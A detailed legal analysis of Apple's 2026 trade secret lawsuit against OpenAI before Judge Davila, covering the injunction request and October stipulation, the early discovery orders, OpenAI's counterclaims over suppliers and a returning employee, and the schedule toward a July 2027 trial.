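Quinn Emanuel, which now represents OpenAI, also represented WeRide, so it should have been able to advise OpenAI well on how Judge Davila responds to missing email.

### What the three cases cannot predict

Neither of Davila's cases tested whether the plaintiff could prove its claims to a jury. WeRide settled with all the defendants thirteen days after the sanctions. Davila ended the case and canceled both injunction orders at the parties' request, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Dismissal of All Claims and Counterclaims Pursuant to FRCP 41(A)(2)* (2020).

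Rivos countersued in September 2023, accusing Apple of using the same "playbook" as in its earlier lawsuit against Gerard Williams, Fortune (2023) reported. Apple and the six engineers then dropped their claims against each other, and the engineers agreed not to open, use or disclose Apple's trade secrets, according to Proskauer. Apple and Rivos paused the case in January 2024 to discuss a settlement and reported reaching one the next month. The settlement allowed Apple to have some of Rivos's systems examined for Apple's information. OpenAI refused a similar arrangement in the summer of 2026.

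Settlements like these are little guide to who would have won, because a defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of fighting it, and a plaintiff with a strong claim may settle if it mainly wants its files back.

The rulings are also an uncertain guide. Davila's earlier decisions do not bind him, and the *Rivos* complaint was Apple's third attempt, written after a forensic investigation. He took more than five months to rule after the *Rivos* hearing, but that is little indication of how long he would take here. Neither of his cases involved an interviewer asking for a competitor's parts or a company misleading a competitor's supplier, so they are of little help in predicting how he would treat those allegations against OpenAI.

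## Apple's request for an injunction and the October agreement

Judge Davila came closest to ruling on Apple's evidence in October 2026, when he considered the company's request for a preliminary injunction. At a hearing on October 14, he said he would probably grant one. The two sides signed an agreement on October 15, he approved it on October 16, and the request ended without a ruling.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

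Federal judges use a four-part test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a Supreme Court case about naval sonar. Environmental groups said that the US Navy's training exercises off Southern California were harming whales and other marine mammals, and lower courts had restricted the Navy's use of sonar. The Ninth Circuit thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm could justify an injunction if the plaintiff's case was strong. The Supreme Court found this too lenient and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. It held that a plaintiff must show that:

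- it is likely to win the lawsuit;
- without an injunction, it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not make up for later;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction; and
- an injunction would be in the public interest.

In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff can still qualify for an injunction by raising "serious questions" about who will win, rather than showing that it will probably win, if the hardships tip sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements.

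When deciding whether to grant an injunction, the judge weighs evidence from both sides, unlike on a motion to dismiss. In the bakery example, Hartley's could defeat Nora's motion to dismiss by alleging that she downloaded the rye schedule. To get an injunction, it would need evidence such as the server log, and Nora could respond with a message in which her old manager asked for the file. Hartley's would also have to show why it couldn't wait for a trial, for example because Millstone was about to publish the schedule in a cookbook.

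Davila could therefore consider the iMessages that OpenAI published and the contents of Chang Liu's MacBook, although neither belonged in a ruling on the motion to dismiss.

A plaintiff can fail to get an injunction and still have a claim that merits a trial. Elon Musk asked for an order that would have stopped OpenAI from making agreements in which investors promised not to fund competitors such as xAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request in March 2025, but his lawsuit reached a trial.

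### What Apple asked for on August 3

Apple asked Davila to bar the defendants from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its confidential information, according to JURIST's *Apple files motion for preliminary injunction against OpenAI in trade secrets case*. Apple also asked him to order them to preserve evidence, let Apple inspect devices and accounts, and return any Apple information they still had. These orders would not have directly stopped OpenAI from building devices or hiring Apple's engineers.

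Apple's most precise evidence was about Liu. Its forensic specialist, Daniel Roffman, submitted a declaration about the files Liu opened after leaving Apple. According to Daring Fireball, Apple says Liu got into its confidential files five times, the last on April 27, and downloaded 37 documents. This evidence gave Apple a good chance of showing that it would probably win at least its claim against Liu.

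Irreparable harm was harder to show. Apple argued that every day without an injunction let OpenAI work more of Apple's information into its hardware, making it "increasingly more difficult to unwind the harm", 9to5Mac reported. The argument is sensible for manufacturing knowledge, because once engineers have used what they know about failed alternatives to choose a process, a judge cannot make them forget that knowledge, and it may be impossible to say how much time it saved them.

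Apple waited more than five months after its February emails to ask for an injunction, which suggests that it did not always see the matter as urgent. Its best answer is that it was still investigating and that some of the downloads took place after February. OpenAI had already agreed not to use Apple's information, which reduced the danger, but Apple could not ask a judge to punish OpenAI for breaking that agreement.

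### The 11 other former employees

Apple also told the court on August 3 that it had reason to believe at least 11 additional former employees had "retained or used" its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360.

TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Apple Says More Ex-Employees May Have Taken Confidential Data to OpenAI*, described the same number of people more cautiously, saying they may have been witnesses or otherwise involved. A witness may have done nothing wrong. "Retained or used" is also broad enough to include someone who forgot to return an old iPhone, perhaps with some information on it, but used nothing at OpenAI.

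Apple's examples included the screenshots that one person allegedly took before an OpenAI interview and work devices that others had kept. Some people contacted Apple about returning devices, perhaps because Apple had written to them. Soon after suing, Apple's lawyers sent individual letters to about a tenth of the 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026).

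Even if all 11 took something, they would make up less than 3 percent of the former Apple employees at OpenAI. Unless they were senior or acted on instructions, that small share is weak evidence of what Apple calls "misappropriation at the organizational level". It is a much better argument for inspecting the devices of a particular group of people.

### OpenAI's opposition

In its August 3 post, OpenAI had called the injunction "completely unnecessary," saying it did not have Apple's secrets. One could reply that an order against using them would then not harm OpenAI. OpenAI's stronger argument was that it could not tell what the order would forbid. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail, and an engineer who spent ten years at Apple cannot easily separate "Apple confidential information" from what he knows about making phones.

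In its August 31 opposition, OpenAI asked Davila to deny the request or at least to "significantly narrow" it, warning that an injunction could "chill employee mobility", Welch reported. The DTSA addresses this concern by barring injunctions that prevent someone from taking a job and by requiring a judge who puts conditions on a person's work to rely on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". These limits would have given OpenAI a strong defense against an order removing former Apple staff from its hardware team, but they do little against an order telling people not to open Apple's files.

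OpenAI also blamed Apple for the harm, an argument similar to one that had once helped Apple. After Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store in 2020, Epic Games's *Epic v Apple Motion for Preliminary Injunction* relied on essentially the same four points as *Winter*. The judge refused to make Apple restore the game because Epic had caused the harm by breaking Apple's rules and could end it by following them again. Apple may have been careless with Liu's login, but it cannot end the alleged harm by closing his account now, because the files are already outside the company.

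The two sides also disagreed about whether Liu had used the files. OpenAI said any Apple documents he opened were "irrelevant" to his work at OpenAI. In a filing the same day, Apple said he had used a confidential circuit schematic in that work, as well as a tool with the same name as one of Apple's internal engineering applications. The shared name is weak evidence without a comparison of the tools. The schematic matters much more, because using it at OpenAI would contradict OpenAI's explanation that Liu opened the files for Apple's benefit.

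In September the defendants asked the court to throw out two expert declarations that Apple had submitted with a 126-page reply brief, according to The News International's *Apple's new evidence sparks pushback from OpenAI lawyers* (2026). They argued that Apple should have disclosed the evidence earlier. Judges often share this concern because the other side normally cannot respond to a reply. Apple had a reasonable excuse for submitting any findings from Liu's MacBook late, since it said on August 31 that OpenAI had only recently handed over the laptop.

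### What an injunction could have cost OpenAI

Aragon Research's *Apple Seeks Injunction to Block OpenAI* predicted that an injunction would "severely disrupt" OpenAI's hardware plans. Such disruption is likely only if the products contain Apple's secrets. If OpenAI had relied on Apple's test procedures or metal finish, it might have had to replace them and retest the device. Otherwise, its main expense would have been proving that it had not used them, by checking engineers' files and recording where each design decision came from.

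OpenAI had some time to spare, since its first device was not due until 2027. But a product due early that year would normally be close to its final design by October 2026, and changes at that stage are expensive.

OpenAI's hardware business was already under one injunction. MacTech (2026) reported that in April 2026 a judge in the same federal court barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for its hardware while a trademark lawsuit by the startup iyO continues. In March, iyO had added trade secret claims to that lawsuit, including claims against Tang Tan. A second injunction would have made it harder for OpenAI to present these cases as isolated complaints by competitors.

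The planned public offering was probably the greater concern. OpenAI hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), which also put the price of OpenAI's first device, a doughnut-shaped speaker, at more than $300. A million sales would bring in a little over $300 million, which is tiny compared with that valuation. Investors would care more about whether OpenAI can build a large hardware business over many years.

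Companies going public in the United States must tell investors about important lawsuits and risks, so OpenAI would have to describe Apple's lawsuit with or without an injunction. If a federal judge had granted one, OpenAI might also have had to report that the judge thought Apple would probably win at least part of the case.

### The hearing on October 14

The hearing was originally scheduled for October 1. At the hearing, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, Claims Journal reported.

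The remark was a serious warning, because Davila had already seen the parties' evidence and, to grant the injunction, would have had to find that Apple met all four parts of the test. It was still only a prediction of how he would rule. He could also have justified a narrow order with strong evidence against Liu and a few others, without believing everything Apple said about OpenAI. The hardship such an order imposes is easy to justify, because it only bans using someone else's secrets.

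Davila was much less comfortable with the inspection, saying that examining every device and repository containing Apple's trade secrets sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit its inspections to a small number of former employees. He said that OpenAI did not have 400 bad apples and that "they have a few bad apples and know who they are."

This was a good way to save the request, but it weakened Apple's description of OpenAI as a company organized around theft. It also brought Apple closer to the position of OpenAI's lawyer Patrick Curran, who in July had wanted to negotiate a detailed plan for inspecting devices once Apple had identified its secrets. By October Apple had given the defendants a preliminary list of those secrets, according to Bot Mutiny.

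OpenAI volunteered during the hearing not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Liu, Tan, Peng and the 11 other former Apple employees also total 14, though this may be a coincidence.

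OpenAI had tried to change the subject that day by accusing a former employee of taking OpenAI's files to Apple. Davila still indicated that Apple would probably get its injunction.

### The terms of the agreement

Apple and all the defendants signed a stipulation on October 15, and Davila made it an order on October 16. The table compares the stipulation's terms, as summarized by The Dispute Index, with the five demands Apple made in July to avoid asking for an injunction.

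| Apple's demand in July | OpenAI's response in July | October order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information | Agreed | The defendants will not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade secret information |
| Halt any ongoing use or disclosure | Agreed | The same promise covers this |
| Preserve all evidence | Agreed | The defendants will not destroy relevant evidence |
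| Allow inspection of devices, cloud storage, email, Slack, Teams and other repositories | No agreement | Apple's expert can inspect forensic images of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information |
| Search OpenAI's systems for Apple's confidential information | No agreement | The reported terms do not include a company-wide search |

The defendants agreed not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information or trade secrets. OpenAI had made much the same promise in July, but Davila can now hold a defendant who breaks it in contempt of court, which can lead to fines or other penalties. Because the promise covers confidential information as well as trade secrets, Apple would not necessarily have to prove that a file was a trade secret to show a breach. OpenAI accepted this broad wording even though Curran had objected to similar wording in July.

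The order requires the defendants to preserve evidence, which they already had a duty to do. Stating the duty in an order makes it harder for anyone to claim a misunderstanding. The defendants had good reason to agree, given Davila's reaction to the missing emails in *WeRide*.

The defendants had 14 days, until about the end of October, to submit forensic images, which are complete copies of what is stored on a device. These can include traces of deleted files and records of when someone opened a document or connected a drive. Apple's expert examines the images, which should help keep Apple's own engineers from browsing OpenAI's designs.

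This third term covers devices and accounts "that hold Apple information", which is a weakness because someone has to know, or admit, that a device holds such information before Apple's expert can see it. The dispute over when Tan acknowledged his external drive shows the risk. Apple did not get a search of OpenAI's systems, which might have found copies that employees had forgotten or hidden.

The order declared Apple's request for an injunction moot, meaning that Davila no longer had to decide it. He did not deny the request, find that Apple had failed the test for an injunction, or find that anyone had taken a trade secret.

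### Whether OpenAI admitted having Apple's secrets

AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) also stated in its headline that OpenAI "seemingly admits" it has the secrets. The article appeared on October 15, the day before Davila approved the agreement, in response to OpenAI's offer at the hearing.

OpenAI's promise not to use Apple's trade secrets is not an admission that it has them. Companies often make such promises to avoid a ruling, and OpenAI had made this one in July while denying Apple's allegations. Apple would also have difficulty presenting the agreement to a jury as an admission, because federal rules generally bar parties from using settlements and offers to prove a disputed claim.

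The inspection term supports AppleInsider's reading more than the promise does. The parties would have little reason to agree to image devices and accounts "that hold Apple information" if they thought there weren't any. But that information could be an old calendar or a public manual, and it could be on a laptop in an employee's home rather than on OpenAI's servers.

The term is still difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that "we do not have" any of Apple's trade secrets. OpenAI had already weakened that statement when it defended Liu by saying he opened Apple's files for Apple's benefit, which concedes that an OpenAI employee had access to them. OpenAI can no longer credibly suggest that there is nothing to look for, though it can still argue that the files contained no trade secrets or never became part of its work.

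### What each side gained

The agreement gave Apple most of what it could realistically have won at the hearing. Davila was probably going to ban the use of Apple's secrets anyway, and he had doubts about a broad inspection. In *Rivos*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in 2023 to make the defendants produce forensic images of the devices and storage locations that had held Apple's information, finding the request unnecessary and disproportionate to the needs of the case. In the OpenAI case, Apple secured images by agreement within about three months of suing.

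The agreement also saved Apple from an appeal. OpenAI could have appealed an injunction immediately, and Apple would normally have had to provide security to cover OpenAI's losses if the injunction was found to be wrong. In exchange, Apple gave up a written finding that it was likely to win, which would not have bound a jury but would have strengthened its position in settlement talks.

OpenAI avoided that finding while preparing to go public, kept its hardware team together, and admitted no wrongdoing. In the iyO case, it had decided in February not to use the disputed name and offered to resolve the matter by agreement. iyO thought the offer gave it too little assurance and won its injunction. The agreement with Apple worked better because OpenAI offered an inspection in addition to a promise.

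The agreement gave Apple's expert a chance to find new evidence. This was a reasonable risk if OpenAI believed its employees' devices would support its account, and perhaps even if it did not, since Apple would probably have obtained many of the same images through discovery.

### What the inspection has shown

Neither side had publicly reported the inspection's results as of early December 2026. However, Apple's allegations about Tan's personal MacBook Air include details that usually come from a forensic examination. Apple made those allegations on November 30, about a month after the deadline for the images.

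Three days before approving the agreement, Davila had separately ordered the defendants to hand over forensic images they had already collected. Apple could have learned about Tan's files from those images rather than through the agreement.

If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI was fortunate to settle the injunction request in October. Apple's evidence at the hearing was strongest against an engineer. By the end of November, Apple was accusing Tan, the head of OpenAI's hardware program, of using Apple's manufacturing costs to plan competing products. That accusation could have supported a broader order and perhaps limits on Tan's own work. Apple can still ask for a new injunction if it finds the October agreement does not protect it.

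## The dismissal request, evidence orders and trial schedule after the October hearing

Judge Davila never ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The defendants withdrew it on November 27, 2026, without giving a reason, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026). That day they also filed counterclaims against Apple in the same lawsuit. Three days later, Apple asked for permission to replace its July complaint with an expanded one. Faisal reported on December 2 that Davila had not yet decided whether to allow it.

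### How the motion ended

The motion was still pending in mid-October, when Claims Journal noted that an injunction would be Davila's first substantive ruling in the dispute. The October agreement made that ruling unnecessary, and the withdrawal meant the motion to dismiss no longer needed a ruling either.

OpenAI most likely withdrew the motion because of its counterclaims. A defendant normally brings counterclaims in its answer to the complaint, and it can put off answering while a motion to dismiss is pending. OpenAI could have left the motion in place, but it would then have been asking Davila to end a lawsuit in which it was bringing 12 claims of its own.

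The motion had also become less useful to OpenAI. Winning it would probably still have let Apple file a corrected complaint, and by late November Apple had much better facts to include. A strict ruling on how precisely a company must describe its secrets could also have hurt OpenAI, whose own trade secret claim must meet the same standard.

The defendants withdrew the motion without conceding that the complaint was adequate. The federal rules let them argue as late as trial that Apple has failed to state a claim. If Davila accepts the new complaint, they can also file a new motion to dismiss it.

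### What the October 13 order gave Apple

Discovery in federal court usually begins only after the two sides have met to plan it. A party that wants evidence sooner must show "good cause". Judges in this district assess that by weighing the party's need for early evidence against the burden on the other side.

Apple argued that logs and metadata on the defendants' devices, which record activity such as when someone opened a file or connected a drive, could disappear. Computers overwrite some of these records in ordinary use, so evidence can be lost during a delay even if nobody deletes anything. Davila called this concern "well-taken", according to Bot Mutiny, and wrote that courts had treated the risk of destruction as good cause. He did not find that anyone had destroyed evidence.

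He granted only part of what Apple wanted:

| Apple's request | Davila's decision |
|---|---|
| Forensic images the defendants had already collected | Granted |
| Guides, scripts, checklists and certain presentations from interviews of Apple candidates for OpenAI's consumer hardware group | Granted |
| Chang Liu's LINE conversations with Alyssa Peng since January 1 | Granted |
| Testimony from Liu, Tang Tan and Peng | Granted, within 30 days after Apple receives all the responses |
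| Testimony from a fourth person | Refused for now |
| Testimony from the companies on subjects including the jobs of Tan, Liu, Peng and one unnamed person | Granted |
| All research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware | Refused, and left to ordinary discovery |
| Everything involving "Apple Originated Information" | Postponed until Apple proposed a narrower definition |

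The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five days for material they had already collected. If they met those deadlines, the three individuals would have had to testify by late November.

The companies' testimony about people's jobs could decide whether OpenAI is liable for Liu's downloads. Apple has to connect the downloads to his work, and a company witness can say what he was designing when he allegedly took the files. The same testimony should show whether Tan and Liu worked for io Products, another OpenAI company or both.

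The interview documents could fill the biggest gap in Apple's original case against Tan, which described his questions but not the candidates' answers. The order covers technical presentations that summarize the interviews or refer to Apple technology or parts. If a presentation records a candidate explaining an unreleased Apple product, Apple would no longer have to ask a judge to infer that this happened.

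Davila's refusal to order OpenAI to produce the research documents leaves Apple with less evidence for its metal-finishing allegation. Those documents would be among the best evidence of whether OpenAI's engineers used Apple's process. But Apple had asked for "all" of them, including work unrelated to Apple, and a judge should hesitate to give a company its competitor's unreleased battery designs early in a case.

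The judge had some sympathy for OpenAI's objections. He called "Apple Originated Information" an "amorphous" term. OpenAI's lawyer had made a similar complaint in July about the phrase "Apple confidential information". The judge also wrote that complying would be "onerous". He called OpenAI's accusation that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous", but he thought it ignored the preliminary list of trade secrets Apple had already provided.

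Faisal dates that list, which had 104 entries, to August 3, two days before the defendants filed a motion arguing that Apple had not identified a protectable secret. They could still argue this, because a motion to dismiss tests the complaint and the list was not part of it. But their objection that they could not tell what Apple was suing over is less convincing given that they already had the list, unless its entries were as vague as the complaint's broadest categories.

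Davila let Apple narrow its requests and try again. AppleInsider reported that by October 28 he had ordered OpenAI to provide more details about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices and tools. The information about tools could help determine whether the engineering application Liu used at OpenAI is similar to the one at Apple or only has the same name.

### Discovery before a ruling on the complaint

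Apple received documents from inside OpenAI while the motion to dismiss was still undecided. xAI had wanted such documents but never got them. Neither plaintiff could search OpenAI's own files.

OpenAI could fairly object that this reverses the order the Supreme Court intended in *Twombly*. A plaintiff with a weak case against a company could use a strong case against one engineer to gain access to the company's files. Davila's limits partly answer this objection because they kept Apple out of OpenAI's product research.

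Apple also had a more urgent reason than xAI, because nobody can recreate a lost log after a judge has finished considering the complaint.

Apple's expanded complaint suggests how much difference access can make, since its most detailed allegations about Tan came after months of court-ordered discovery.

### The employee who went back to Apple

On October 14, hours before the injunction hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It told Davila that a former OpenAI employee had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts, Claims Journal reported. The man had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple. OpenAI said the files included images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. It also said he had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives.

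OpenAI asked for time to investigate and potentially file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. It did not yet know whether Apple had the confidential information or had used it.

Apple replied that it had policies against using former employers' confidential information and had found no evidence to support the accusation. It also said OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against its own employees. Apple complained that OpenAI had filed without notice, according to Bot Mutiny. Apple asked for more specific details and offered to help investigate, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

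Apple was now complaining of too little warning and detail, as OpenAI had earlier. Apple's denial has the same limit as OpenAI's denials in August, because a company that searches its own systems and finds nothing may have missed files on an employee's phone.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in its counterclaims. The man spent six months at OpenAI and returned to Apple in June. He allegedly sent dozens of documents about a prototype to personal phone numbers, and in July presented OpenAI's hardware plans to senior Apple staff "at Apple's request", Faisal reported. The "dozens" may be a subset of the hundred files OpenAI mentioned in October, or OpenAI may have revised its count. OpenAI also wrote that taking the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". It based this on the timing, which is equally consistent with him disliking the job and behaving badly on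 his way out.

### The other counterclaims

The filing is 81 pages long (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*). OpenAI filed it together with io Products, Tan and Liu. The claims include trade secret theft under federal law, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law.

The most serious new accusation concerns companies that manufacture for both Apple and OpenAI. OpenAI says Apple demanded that suppliers identify which of their people worked on OpenAI projects, and pressed at least one supplier to stop working with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, one supplier moved its OpenAI production to a night shift, others moved or rescheduled meetings so that Apple would not see them with OpenAI, and another dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple". OpenAI did not name the suppliers.

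To win a claim for interference with a contract in California, OpenAI would have to show that it had a valid contract, that Apple knew about it and meant to disrupt it, and that Apple's conduct disrupted it and caused harm. OpenAI's best example is the supplier that dropped its work, if that supplier had already signed a contract. If the work was only planned, or if the supplier could end the contract whenever it liked, OpenAI would also have to show that Apple did something wrongful apart from the interference itself. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court explained that businesses may compete for relationships that either side is free to leave.

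Apple could say that it was protecting its secrets. If it believes someone misled one of its suppliers into performing Apple's metal-finishing process, it has a reason to ask who at that supplier works for OpenAI. That would not excuse a threat to withdraw Apple's business unless the supplier dropped a competitor, and such a threat might also raise antitrust questions. The suppliers' testimony will matter a great deal, but they may be reluctant to testify against their largest customer.

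OpenAI has extended its argument about personal iCloud accounts to say that Apple makes it hard for departing employees to separate work files from private ones, and then accuses them of theft. Its lawyers compared leaving Apple to checking out of the Eagles' Hotel California. OpenAI also says Apple keeps looking at former employees' devices and accounts. The defendants object that Apple's lawsuit relied on unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages.

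If Apple read private messages without permission, it could be liable regardless of what Liu did. It might still be able to use the messages as evidence, because civil courts do not automatically exclude evidence that a private party obtained improperly. Apple has said its evidence came from devices it issued, so whether it acted improperly may depend on whose device each message was on and what its employees had agreed to.

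An Apple spokesperson called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit" and said OpenAI had "already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information", Inquisitr reported. The second statement is misleading without the background, because the October order recorded the defendants' own promise, not a finding against them.

The spokesperson also said the case was about deliberate theft and "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". That answers the Hotel California argument for Liu's alleged downloads, but it makes it harder for Apple to rely on employees who merely forgot to return a laptop.

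### OpenAI's accusation under its own test

OpenAI's lawyers proposed a test for Apple in August. Under that test, OpenAI's own claim about the returning employee is strong on the improper act but weaker on identifying a secret and showing that the secret qualifies for protection.

"Engineering and manufacturing data" and "information about suppliers" are the kinds of categories that OpenAI called too general when Apple used them. OpenAI can be more specific by describing individual documents about the prototype, just as Apple can point to its logic-board presentation. It may have done so in the 81 pages. If not, it is relying on a looser standard than the one it wanted Davila to apply to Apple.

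Plans for an unreleased device can clearly be valuable because they are secret, but not every detail will qualify, since the first device's shape and likely price have already appeared in the press. OpenAI must also allege that it took reasonable precautions. Its attack on Apple's security makes this awkward because, by OpenAI's own account, an employee sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts over at most six months. One lapse does not make a company's precautions unreasonable, but Apple makes the same argument about Liu's login.

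The alleged July presentation makes it much easier for OpenAI to plead an improper act. The man already worked for Apple, so OpenAI avoids the timing problem that defeated Apple's claim against Rivos. OpenAI also describes an audience of senior staff and a request from Apple. Apple's July complaint made no allegation this direct about what OpenAI received.

Apple could defend itself with Lin's June ruling for OpenAI, which was based on whether OpenAI "knowingly obtained or used" xAI's information, in the words of Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. That defense depends largely on what Apple requested. If a manager asked the man to talk about trends in AI devices and he volunteered OpenAI's plans, Apple looks more like the passive recipient Lin described. If Apple asked for OpenAI's hardware plans, the request went well beyond his past work. Either way, senior people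 at a company as secretive as Apple would have had trouble believing they were entitled to hear a competitor's unreleased plans.

OpenAI still has to connect the files to the presentation. It wants the judge to infer that a man who had taken documents about a prototype used them when he described OpenAI's hardware plans. The inference is reasonable, but it resembles the one OpenAI called speculation when Apple said a candidate saved files about a secret project hours before Tan asked about it. OpenAI's inference is stronger because OpenAI alleges what the man presented, whereas Apple did not report the candidate's answer.

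The claim would therefore probably survive a motion to dismiss under the ordinary plausibility standard, and Apple's claim against Liu should too. Under the stricter standard in OpenAI's August briefs, the first claim would survive only if OpenAI identified particular documents and tied them to the meeting.

OpenAI's state-law claims also raise a consistency problem. OpenAI argued in the xAI case that California's trade secrets statute displaces such claims, and Apple can now make the same argument against any unfair competition claim that rests on the returning employee's files. The supplier claims are safer because they concern threats rather than stolen information.

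### Apple's request to file a new complaint

Apple could have amended its complaint once without permission in the three weeks after the August motion, but it chose to defend the original. It now needs the defendants' consent or Davila's approval to amend it. *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026) treats the amendment as already made, although Davila had not approved it when the article appeared.

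Federal judges are supposed to "freely give leave when justice so requires". They consider delay, bad faith and whether the new claims would be futile, but in the Ninth Circuit unfair prejudice to the other side matters most. OpenAI could object that Apple has more than quadrupled its list of alleged secrets less than eight months before trial. But Apple says much of the new material came from Tan's computer, after he swore that he took steps to remove Apple's information. Davila will probably allow the amendment.

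The recent filings also include a more serious allegation about Liu. According to Qureshi, Apple says Liu used its circuit designs in the LTspice simulator at OpenAI and then trained an AI agent to run simulations using Apple's engineering methods. Apple argues that this makes its secrets more likely to spread through OpenAI's systems. The size of that risk depends on what "trained" means. OpenAI may be able to find and delete the instructions and example files if Liu only gave them to an existing agent, but if someone adjusted a model using Apple's designs, removing their influence would be much harder.

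This account conflicts with the defendants' expert report on Liu's use of AI platforms. Records of what the agent opened should help resolve the conflict, which is another reason Apple was concerned about losing logs.

Apple's accusation about destroyed evidence also goes further than it did in October. Qureshi reports that Apple now says Liu and Peng's June messages prove that evidence was deliberately destroyed before laptops were handed over for inspection. An agreement to wipe a device is evidence of a plan, but Apple would still need the device or another record to show that someone carried it out.

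### The schedule to July 2027

The trial is due to begin on July 19, 2027, a little over a year after Apple sued, which leaves limited time for another dispute over the complaint.

If Davila approves the amendment, Apple will have seven days to file it and the defendants another 30 to respond. If he signed the order on December 7, Apple could file as late as December 14, and the defendants could respond as late as January 13. If they responded with a new motion to dismiss, Davila could not ordinarily hear it before mid-February, because the court's rules normally require at least 35 days' notice before a hearing. He took more than five months to rule after the hearing in *Rivos*, and a similar wait here would extend past the trial date.

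Apple ordinarily has 21 days to respond to the counterclaims, which would be December 18, though a new complaint could change the timetable. Apple could ask Davila to dismiss them, but it would then be arguing that OpenAI had described its own secrets too vaguely, and OpenAI could quote Apple's August brief in reply.

Apple will also have to shorten its list. No judge has found that any of the 481 items is a trade secret, and a jury could not sensibly consider them one by one. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a trade secrets case over self-driving cars that went to trial in 2018, the judge made Waymo cut more than a hundred alleged secrets to fewer than ten. The judge in Apple's case could also remove weak items at summary judgment, where OpenAI's argument about vague categories may have a better chance than it would have had on the motion OpenAI withdrew.

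Davila could postpone the trial or hear the counterclaims separately, since threats to suppliers have little to do with whether Liu downloaded a circuit schematic. If the trial goes ahead in July, OpenAI's first device may already be on sale. Apple is seeking an order against products built with its information, so a loss could force OpenAI to change or withdraw a device that customers have already bought.
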